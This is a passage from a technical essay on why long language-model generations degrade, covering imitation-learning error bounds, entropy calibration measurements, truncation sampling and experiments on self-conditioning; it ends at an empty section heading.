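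Razied accepted the point about factual errors and fell back on a different claim, that long sampled texts become extremely improbable under the distribution of human text. Let p be the human distribution and q the model's, and treat both as processes with a constant entropy per token. A typical human text of n tokens then has a probability of about exp(−n·H(p)) under p. A typical text from the model has a probability under p of about

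exp(−n · [D(q ‖ p) + H(q)])

The bracket can be smaller than H(p). In the tea example at temperature 0.7, it is 0.038 + 0.804 = 0.842 nats, while H(p) is 1.033, so text sampled at that temperature is more probable under the human distribution than human text is. This contradicts Razied's argument that the bracket is always larger than H(p) and that the ratio of the two probabilities therefore shrinks exponentially with length. Even where Razied's inequality holds, improbable text can still be coherent, as the post's author replied.

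### Bounds from imitation learning

Razied also compared language models to robots that learn by copying an expert. Research on this kind of learning, called imitation learning, has more exact results on how errors grow. In this research, a state is everything the learner observes before acting, and the horizon T is the number of steps. For a language model, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the total expected cost when the learner's policy π chooses the actions.

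Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε, on average, in states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short informal derivation. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert. If it errs independently with probability ε at each step, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, the learner never recovers and incurs the maximum loss at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected total loss of at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

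With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. The sum is 4.9, about half the bound. A learner whose mistakes did not affect later steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

Quadratic growth is possible, not just an artefact of the proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor with error rate ε makes an expected

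T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes when it has to rely on its own earlier outputs. For the same values of ε and T, this is 4.7. The formula is exactly the expected number of off-track steps in a two-state chain where a and b both equal ε. A predictor like this returns to the right track only when a second error happens to cancel the first. Its mistakes grow quadratically at first and then settle down to half of all steps.

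### DAgger and recoverability

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that the growth can be linear if two things change. First, ε has to be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert in the states that the learner itself visits. Second, the recoverability parameter u, the most that one mistake can cost once the expert takes over, has to be small. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof compares a series of runs. In the first, the expert takes every step. In the next, the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, and so on until the learner takes every step. Between neighbouring runs, who acts changes at only one step. Their costs differ only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε on average, and the expected difference is then at most u. There are T comparisons, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by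 at most uTε.

With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for the quadratic bound. This improvement depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes. If it can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant, but if a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. The improvement also depends on getting ε down to 0.001 in the learner's own states. A learner that disagrees with the expert 0.1% of the time in familiar states but 5% of the time in its own has a bound of 5, even with u = 1.

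Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce the second error rate:

1. Collect runs by the expert and train a policy to imitate them.
2. Let the trained policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

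After enough rounds, the data covers the kinds of states the learner's mistakes lead to. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and applies to the best policy found along the way. Its ε is the error of the best policy in the class on all the states collected, so DAgger cannot help much if no policy in the class can imitate the expert on those states. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

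Asking the expert does not always help, despite the linear bound. Rajaraman and colleagues considered problems with |S| states, an episode length of H (the horizon that Ross and colleagues call T) and N episodes of data. They proved that for any learning algorithm, even one that can query the expert in every state it visits, there is a problem on which it loses at least about |S|H²/N compared with the expert. With N episodes, some states will remain unvisited, and the learner has no information about what to do in them. The proof constructs a problem in which a learner that reaches such a state cannot recover for the rest of the episode, so u is large.

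Plain imitation of a deterministic expert achieves the same rate, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case. Doubling the episode length then requires four times as many episodes to keep the total loss the same. Earlier work had not settled this. Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example assumed a learner that makes errors at a given rate, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that plain imitation would solve that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

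The result is hard to apply to language models, because it treats every state as a separate thing to learn. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion two-token prefixes, so the bound is useless for texts of realistic length. A language model has to generalize from one prefix to others. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a learner that knows exactly how actions change the state can reduce the dependence on length from H² to at most H^1.5. This applies to language models, since the next prefix is always the old one plus the chosen token, but the improved bound still depends on the number of states.

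### When the model can represent the true distribution

Foster and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion by using the fact that minimizing log loss maximizes the likelihood of whole texts. Suppose there are |Π| candidate models, one of them is exactly right, and training uses n texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

D²(model, truth) ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

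where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole texts. This distance adds up (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all texts x, and like total variation distance, it is zero only when the distributions agree. The length of the texts does not appear in the bound.

To turn this into a bound on performance, Foster and colleagues first take a deterministic expert, for whom only one token is right after each prefix. They consider the probability that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in a text. Up to the first disagreement, both have written the same tokens. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the model is writing, so a measurement on the expert's texts carries over to the model's own. A text without any disagreement earns the same reward as the expert's, and a text with one loses at most R, the largest possible reward for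 a whole text. The expected loss is then at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

For a million candidate models, 100,000 texts and 95% confidence, this is 0.14% of R, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000.

The guarantee is consistent with LeCun's formula. A model with an error rate of 0.001 per token would disagree with the expert somewhere in 99.3% of texts of 5,000 tokens, so very few training texts would be needed to rule it out in favor of the correct candidate. Small error rates are easier to detect in longer training texts, so the e that remains after training shrinks as those texts get longer. LeCun's argument and the quadratic bound both hold e fixed while length increases. The guarantee applies only to outputs of the same length as the training texts, so it does not cover a model that writes far longer ones.

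Several other conditions matter:

- **The candidates must share parameters across positions.** A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the number of candidates need not grow with length. If the model had to learn each position separately, log|Π| would grow in proportion to length, and the quadratic growth could return when every step carries its own reward.
- **Human writers are not deterministic.** For a random expert, the guaranteed loss shrinks with the square root of n instead of n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many texts. With a single pass-or-fail reward, the bound still doesn't depend on length. With a reward at every step, the number of texts needed can grow with the square of the length, even for methods that can query the expert.
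- **The task must not become harder as it gets longer.** Foster and colleagues trained a small transformer to complete strings of nested brackets, copying another transformer of the same design. Longer strings led to worse performance for the same number of training examples.

They attribute the bracket result to longer strings requiring a more complex model, and the expert's weights did grow larger with length. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where a longer run is more of the same task, the loss did not grow noticeably between 50 and 500 steps. The bracket task is the closest of their experiments to language, and the only one in which greater length substantially hurt performance.

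### When it cannot

No language model can represent the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the right answer is not among the candidates. They compare the model that training selects with the best candidate available:

D²(selected model, truth) ≤ C · D²(best candidate, truth) + statistical error

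The statistical error disappears as the data grows. C measures how much the training method amplifies the unavoidable error. With log loss, C can grow in proportion to the text length H, even if every candidate gives every token a reasonable probability. If some candidates give almost no probability to tokens that do occur, C can be infinite.

An invented example with two candidates shows how log loss can pick the wrong one. Model A is perfect on 99.9% of prompts. On the remaining 0.1%, it gives each correct token only a tenth of the probability it should have. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere and gives 0.2% of its probability at each step to tokens that no person would write there. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the extra log loss is as follows:

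| | Extra log loss per text, on average | Share of sampled texts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.3 nats | at most 0.1% |
| Model B | 2.0 nats | 86% |

Model B has the lower log loss, although most of its texts contain a stray token. Model A rarely fails, but each failure adds 2.3 nats of loss for every token of the text, which over 1,000 tokens is enough to outweigh 999 perfect texts. At 100 tokens, B would still have the lower log loss, but only 18% of its texts would contain a stray token. Choosing B therefore does more harm as texts get longer, while A stays equally good.

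Rohatgi and colleagues found two modifications that keep C roughly proportional to H. One trains several models on separate parts of the data and then selects among them with a more robust test. The other mixes the true probability of each token into the loss, so that no single token can incur an enormous penalty. This second method works in distillation, where a teacher can supply the true probabilities, but not with human text, where they are unavailable. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that minimizes a sum of single-token losses can do better in general. In the example behind this proof, the best candidate's error is 2⁻ᴴ, which is so small that multiplying it by H is harmless in practice. The proof therefore rules out a better guarantee but doesn't show that real models suffer from the problem.

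The training data contains enough information to avoid the amplification. A method called the ρ-estimator keeps C constant at any length. It compares candidates in pairs by the probability they give to whole texts, but caps the influence of each text. In the example, 99.9% of texts are more probable under model A, and the rest can no longer outweigh them. The method is hard to compute because it has to search for a model that does well in comparison with every other candidate.

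Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether some other efficient algorithm could do the same. They studied a simplified class of language models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Their result relies on a standard assumption from cryptography, that learning parities with noise is hard. This task means finding a hidden rule about whether certain bits add up to an even or odd number when some of the answers are wrong. If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C constant for this class, or even make it grow more slowly than every power of H. The theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm with C close to √H, for example. It concerns the worst case and does not apply if the learner can see the true token probabilities.

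More computation can partly reduce error amplification. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a text of H tokens in blocks of K tokens and lowers the amplification factor C to about H/K. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply as K increases. Ignoring constants, using blocks of H^(1/3) tokens would reduce the amplification factor for a 1,000-token text from 1,000 to around 100.

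These limits apply to learning from a fixed set of texts or from losses on single tokens. Whether a learner can avoid them in general by interacting with an expert is an open question, but it can in some cases. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a condition on the policy class under which interactive learning avoids quadratic growth even though the learner cannot imitate the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn whatever the first one was. A learner that has only demonstrations must learn the complicated pattern, and the number of examples it needs grows with the pattern's complexity. DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to correct it at the second, and the number of episodes it needs does not depend on how complicated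 the first step is.

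## Rising entropy in long generations

How far real models drift depends on how often they make errors and how well they recover, and theory cannot predict either. Measuring exposure bias requires a second model as a reference, but an entropy test requires only the model itself and a collection of human texts.

### Entropy calibration

For a model q, take two averages at each position t:

Hₜ = average of −log q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) over texts the model wrote

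Lₜ = average of −log q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) over texts people wrote

Hₜ is the entropy per step, and Lₜ is the log loss at the same position. The entropy calibration error over n tokens is the average gap between them:

calibration error = (1/n) · Σₜ (Hₜ − Lₜ)

A model is entropy calibrated if this error is zero. A perfect model has zero error at every position, because its texts and human texts follow the same distribution. In the tea example, where human writers follow the T = 1 column exactly, lowering the temperature to 0.7 gives an error of 0.804 − 1.077 = −0.273 nats, and raising it to 1.5 gives 1.208 − 1.067 = +0.141 nats.

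*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that log loss on human text declines slowly as the context grows, because some tokens become almost certain. A calibrated model's entropy per step should therefore also fall slightly during generation. If it rises instead, the text the model has generated is making the next token harder and harder for it to predict.

High-entropy text tends to be bad. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts written by Qwen2.5-14B by entropy and printed a few at random. Those below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from the training data, such as a numbered list of tropical storms. Those around 2.5 nats read like ordinary encyclopedia articles. Those near 5 were incoherent, and one at 7.6 was a jumble of characters and broken code. The effect is smaller within otherwise readable text. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that in long stories by two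 Qwen3 instruction-tuned models, passages containing consistency errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole.

A calibrated model can still write badly. A model that ignores context and draws each word according to its overall frequency has an entropy exactly equal to its log loss, but it produces nonsense. Errors can also cancel out, because the test compares averages. If half of a model's outputs are stuck in loops and the other half are gibberish, the average entropy may still match the log loss. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence of stability, although a gap that widens with length is good evidence of instability.

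### The first measurements

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied this test to four models. They generated more than 500 texts with each model and measured the entropy at the 700th word. The table gives the results as perplexities, which can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The first two models are LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

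| Model | Training corpus | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had the best perplexity on human text and the largest rise in entropy, although the corpora differ too much for a strict comparison. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's data, so Braverman and colleagues used New York Times articles as the human text.

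They also proved a limit on how large the gap can get. If the model's error is ε nats per token, the vocabulary has M words and the text has n words, then

|log loss − entropy per step| ≤ √(2ε(n + 1)) · (log M + log(1/ε)/n)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality. Log loss and entropy are both averages of −log q, the first over real text and the second over the model's own text. They can differ greatly only if the two distributions are far apart or −log q can be very large. The proof caps −log q by mixing a small share of uniformly random text into the model.

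With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of a millionth of a nat per token, the bound is 0.16 nats at 100 words, 0.48 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000. With an error of 0.001 nats per token, the bound is useless by 1,000 words because it exceeds the entropy of picking words uniformly at random.

Braverman and colleagues give an example that comes close to this worst case. At each step of an n-word text, the model has a 1/n chance of switching permanently to random words. For n = 1,000, this adds only about 0.001 nats per word to its log loss, but by the last word the model has switched in 63% of texts. If its normal entropy is 3 nats, its average entropy at that point is about 7.9 nats. As in LeCun's argument, the effect is large because the model never recovers.

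### Does scale help?

Six years later, Cao and colleagues repeated the test on 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). The models continued three kinds of human text:

- Wikipedia articles, from the WikiText-103 dataset
- Short stories, from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and replies on Reddit
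- Solutions to programming problems, from CodeContests

Cao and colleagues gave each model 128 tokens of a human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and sampled up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. They used 5,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

Log loss on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly with position. Entropy on the models' own texts was higher, and the gap grew as the texts got longer. The gap grew about as fast in the largest models as in the smallest on articles and stories, but more slowly in larger models on code.

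Cao and colleagues generated text with the models at full precision but computed probabilities with weights rounded to 4 bits. This mismatch may have shifted the curves somewhat, though it would not obviously make the gap grow with length. The length limit matters more, because reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens and the experiment cannot show whether entropy keeps rising, levels off or falls after the first thousand.

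### The rare-token model

Larger models have much lower log loss, so it is surprising that their entropy rises just as fast on prose. Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on a deliberately simple model of training and generation:

1. Training data consists of m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α.
2. The model counts how often each token occurred and generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to those counts.
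3. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it derails. From then on, its entropy is higher by a constant C.

If q is the probability of drawing such a token at any step, the expected entropy after t steps is

Hₜ = H₀ + C · [1 − (1 − q)ᵗ] ≈ H₀ + C·q·t

While q·t is small, the approximation holds and entropy rises linearly, so the total excess over n tokens is about C·q·n²/2. This is the same quadratic growth as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation learning.

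More data lowers q, but the rate depends on α. The tokens that occur exactly once are mostly those with a probability of around 1/m. In a power law, these tokens have ranks of around m^(1/α), so the number of them grows in proportion to m^(1/α). Each accounts for 1/m of the counts, which gives

q ∝ m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

A thousand times more data makes derailing ten times less likely when α = 1.5 (an exponent of −1/3), but only halves the probability when α = 1.114 (an exponent of −0.10). As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero, and a larger corpus introduces new rare tokens almost as fast as it provides enough examples to learn the old ones.

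To test this, Cao and colleagues estimated α from the frequencies of the 5,000 most common words in each dataset. They then measured how calibration error changed with model size, assuming that developers increase data in proportion to parameters.

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
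| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, the error is proportional to m^(−0.10), so dividing it by 10 requires m to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.10), or 10¹⁰. Starting from DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, that would take about 3 × 10²³ tokens, far more text than exists. With the exponent of −0.35 measured for code in the newer families, m would need to grow by a factor of about 700.

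The predictions are roughly right, but this is a weak test of the theory. The two prose datasets have similar values of α, so the comparison is mostly between prose and code, which differ in many other ways. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires α to be above 1 for the probabilities to sum to 1. The positive exponent for WikiText is therefore outside the formula's range. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied data, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check this.

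The theory also cannot be about literal tokens, because practically every entry in a vocabulary of 128,000 occurs many times in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and situations follow a similar power law, so for any model, some always appear only once in its training data. This is plausible, but α may differ between words and ideas, and they did not test whether real models derail because of rare ideas.

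The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the model never recovers. Suppose q = 0.0005 and C = 5 nats. Without recovery, entropy rises by 2.0 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the model returns to normal with probability 0.01 per token, as in Miranda's two-state chain, the rise levels off at about 0.24 nats within a few hundred tokens. The measured entropy grows steadily, which suggests that base models sampled at temperature 1 recover slowly or incompletely, although a gradual drift with no single derailing token could produce a similar curve.

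### Falling entropy under truncation

Other measurements seem to contradict these results. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. In both base and post-trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, it usually fell as the text got longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

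Truncation most likely explains the disagreement. Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9 and calculated entropy after truncation, so their models could not draw from the tail of the distribution, the least probable tokens, which together hold up to 10% of the probability. In a text of 1,000 tokens, untruncated sampling could draw as many as 100 tokens from that tail. If rare tokens derail a model, top-p removes most of the cause, and the truncated entropy would not show a growing tail. The two groups also used different prompts and tasks, so settling the matter would require measuring the same models with and without truncation.

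Yang and colleagues also replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell as the model wrote more. So a strange prefix need not raise entropy permanently, at least when truncation keeps out new rare tokens. This counts against the rare-token model's assumption that derailment is permanent. But it doesn't prove that the text became good again, since entropy also falls when a model gets stuck in a loop.

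### What stability costs

Truncation and low temperatures prevent the rise in entropy by making unlikely tokens less probable, whether or not those tokens would do any harm. This increases log loss on human text, so Cao and colleagues treat this loss as a measure of lost diversity. Truncation makes the loss infinite if a human text contains a removed token, so temperature is easier to study.

In the Llama and Qwen models, each of the four lower temperatures tested, from 0.95 to 0.8, reduced entropy but increased log loss. The temperature at which the calibration error reached zero was similar for small and large models, as one would expect if both are similarly miscalibrated. This may explain why people use similar sampling settings for small and large models.

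Instruction tuning had the same two effects. In the Qwen2.5 family, both were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models had less entropy than log loss, making them overconfident instead of underconfident. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect this was due to a problem with the tokenizer configuration, the settings that control how software splits text into tokens.

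An assistant trained to answer questions may predict the next line of a Reddit story badly because it has learned a different style, so part of the rise in log loss may have little to do with diversity.

Yang and colleagues used intermediate versions of some models to compare stages of post-training on story writing. In one openly published RLHF pipeline, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, or DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered it only to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning also had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, where it reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

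Overall, post-training made the branching factor two to five times smaller, and at the start of an output it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A reduction in the first few tokens fits noise suppression and cannot come from recovery, because the model has not yet made any mistakes to recover from. Neither study measured models directly after RLVR, which often lowers entropy further. But Yang and colleagues included models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and on multiple-choice questions these had a lower branching factor than ordinary instruction-tuned models at every length compared.

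How much diversity a truncation rule must give up depends on which tokens it removes. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared truncation rules on 29 instruction-tuned models. At one step in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, top-p kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. A newer rule, top-nσ, kept 3 at both temperatures because it keeps tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score, and raising the temperature shrinks the scores and their standard deviation equally. Across 133 combinations of rule, setting and temperature, the typical number of tokens kept had a rank correlation of −0.77 with text quality, as graded by another language model.

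To test whether the extra tokens were the cause, Roush and colleagues chose the permitted tokens at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only afterwards. Min-p's quality score then stayed above 4 out of 10 up to temperature 3, whereas it fell to just over 1 in the usual order, with temperature applied first. Randomness among plausible tokens did almost no harm, but allowing implausible ones made the text much worse. A sampler can therefore keep some of its diversity with little loss of quality, though it still loses any good continuations among the deleted tokens.

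Truncation did not stop quality from declining over very long texts. Roush and colleagues made ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction by blocking the token that ends an output. At temperature 1, quality started at about 5 out of 10 and fell to about 2.5 under every truncation rule. The decline was the same with top-nσ, which usually left only one token to choose from, so rare tokens can hardly be responsible. Roush and colleagues describe failures in long texts as an accumulation of small sampling errors, but this result suggests another cause, such as repetition or the difficulty of continuing a story past its natural end.

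### Taking future entropy into account

Braverman and colleagues showed that applying temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens can, in theory, calibrate a model without raising its log loss. The adjusted model gives each text a probability proportional to q(text)^(1+α), where q(text) is the original model's probability and α is a single number chosen to minimize log loss on human text. This is difficult in practice because turning these values into probabilities requires a sum over every possible text.

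Tempering whole texts is not the same as tempering each token, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves. Suppose a model can begin with A, with probability 0.4, or B, with probability 0.6. After A only one continuation is possible, while after B there are six equally likely ones. With α = 1, tempering whole texts squares their probabilities:

| First token | Original probability | Each token tempered | Whole texts tempered |
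|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Tempering each token favours B because B is more likely at the first step. Tempering whole texts favours A because the only text that begins with A has a probability of 0.4, while each text that begins with B has a probability of 0.1.

Cao and colleagues approximate this effect one token at a time, with a method called future-entropy scaling. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token as follows:

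new probability ∝ q(token | prefix)^(1+α) · exp(−α · future entropy)

A token's future entropy is the model's total expected entropy over the rest of the text if it chooses that token. In the example, it is 0 after A and log 6 after B. With α = 1, the two weights are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6²/6 = 0.06, so A again has a probability of 0.73.

Ordinary temperature treats all tokens of equal probability alike, while this method can distinguish between them by their future entropy. If "lamp" usually leads into a coherent joke, its future entropy is modest and it keeps more of its probability, but if it usually leads to gibberish, its future entropy is high and the method suppresses it. The method could therefore remove tokens that lead to gibberish while keeping unusual ones that people use.

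The proof that it avoids the trade-off has two parts. First, setting α to zero gives back the original model, so choosing α at each position to minimize log loss cannot increase it. Second, at the best α, a small change in α no longer affects the log loss. Cao and colleagues consider a text in which a person writes everything before a given position and the model writes everything after it. They show that this second condition makes the expected total penalty for the text the same whether the person or the model chooses the token at that position.

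Applying this at every position leads step by step from text written entirely by people, whose expected penalty is the log loss, to text written entirely by the model, whose expected penalty is the entropy. The log loss and the entropy must therefore be equal. If the estimates of future entropy are imperfect, the remaining calibration error per token is at most about twice their average error, plus a small term for not finding the best α exactly.

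The method requires far too much computation to use as described. It needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every candidate token at every position, which is about 131 million predictors for texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000. Training each one requires sampling many complete continuations. The proof also holds only if the predictors are accurate on new text, which Cao and colleagues did not test.

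A version that takes less compute looks only one step ahead. Braverman and colleagues tried this on an LSTM, adjusting each word's probability according to the entropy of the next prediction. This lowered the perplexity of the model's long outputs by almost 20 points. The guarantee for this version covers only the entropy one step ahead, not the entropy over the whole text.

Recent work on reasoning has returned to tempering whole texts, this time to get more correct answers rather than to calibrate entropy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to ordinary low-temperature sampling with each token's probability multiplied by a correction that depends on how probable its continuations are. This correction, which plays the same role as future entropy in Cao and colleagues' formula, remains difficult to estimate well. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time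 Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examines samplers that repeatedly revise a draft or maintain many partial texts at once, and finds that they do not reproduce the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

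## When past mistakes cause new ones

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the context already contains its own mistakes. On tasks with one right answer at every step, experimenters can count the mistakes and test whether earlier ones cause later ones. A rise in entropy isn't enough for this test because it doesn't show how many mistakes a model makes.

Long tasks can also fail for reasons other than self-conditioning. If the error rate is constant, as in LeCun's formula, a mistake is no more likely at step 100 than at step 1, and long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps. If a long context is itself harmful, a mistake is more likely at step 100 even when every earlier step was right. Under self-conditioning, a mistake at step 100 is more likely after a history with mistakes than after an equally long history without them.

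Observation alone cannot separate self-conditioning from the effects of context length and problem difficulty. Later steps have both longer contexts and more earlier mistakes, and a problem that is hard for the model will probably cause mistakes early as well as late. To isolate self-conditioning, an experimenter has to change the earlier mistakes while keeping the problem and the context length the same.

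### The running-total task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

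Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model wrongly replies 87 and then correctly updates 87 to 56, it has made only one mistake. Task accuracy is the share of runs that contain no mistake up to a given turn.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would stay above 50% until turn 69.

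Step accuracy fell over successive turns. The models remained almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers, but their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total.

### Histories with planted mistakes

To find out why step accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn because of the length of the history. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong replies rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

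Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. With a correct history, the very large models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100. They still got worse as the number of mistakes planted in the history increased, so scale did not eliminate self-conditioning.

If a model restored the right total after an earlier error, step accuracy would count the correction as a mistake. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the decline, because even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without written reasoning.

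Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals acts as a set of examples of getting totals wrong. They also connect self-conditioning to hallucination snowballing, where one false statement leads a model to make more. Razied's chatbot commenting on chess is an example.

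In the running-total task, the model needs its previous answer to compute the next one. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a task where each answer depends only on the prompt. The model converts a DNA sequence letter by letter, swapping A with T and C with G. Amit et al. changed earlier letters in the model's output, either replacing correct letters with wrong ones or correcting wrong ones, and had the model write a later letter again.

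Making correct letters wrong lowered accuracy more than correcting wrong ones raised it. The share of correct letters in the whole output mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten, so a few recent correct letters do not make up for a bad start. Longer outputs were less accurate at the same share of mistakes, but 95% of that decline occurred within the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues estimated this length effect statistically and did not vary length directly, so it is less certain than the effect of the mistakes.

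An invented example shows how self-conditioning can raise the error rate. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is e₀ plus c times the share of earlier steps that were wrong. For c below 1, the error rate drifts towards

long-run error rate = e₀ / (1 − c)

With e₀ = 2%, the long-run error rate is 4% for c = 0.5 and 10% for c = 0.8. When c = 0.8, halving e₀ lowers the long-run rate to 5%, while halving c lowers it to 3.3%. Noise suppression can reduce e₀, but c is smaller in a model that has learned to disregard its earlier mistakes.

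### Where the mistakes come from

Sinha and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, then repeated the first experiment at temperature 0. Accuracy again fell over the turns, and larger models again stayed accurate for more turns, so sampling noise cannot explain the mistakes at temperature 0.

Sinha and colleagues drew several answers at each turn from a Gemma3 model and kept the most common one, which brought only a marginal improvement. This also suggests that the mistakes were not just independent unlucky draws, because majority voting would have removed nearly all of those. With nine independent draws that are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority is wrong only about three times in 100,000.

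Sampling noise is therefore not the main source of mistakes in this task, and lowering the temperature cannot prevent most of them. This may not hold for open-ended writing at temperature 1, where many more draws have several plausible outcomes and a bad draw can easily cause the first mistake. Self-conditioning should then amplify that mistake in the same way, because the next prefix contains the token the model wrote but no information about whether it was an unlucky draw. The repeat at temperature 0 did not include the planted histories, so it does not show whether the strength of self-conditioning depends on temperature.

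### Carrying a mistake forward

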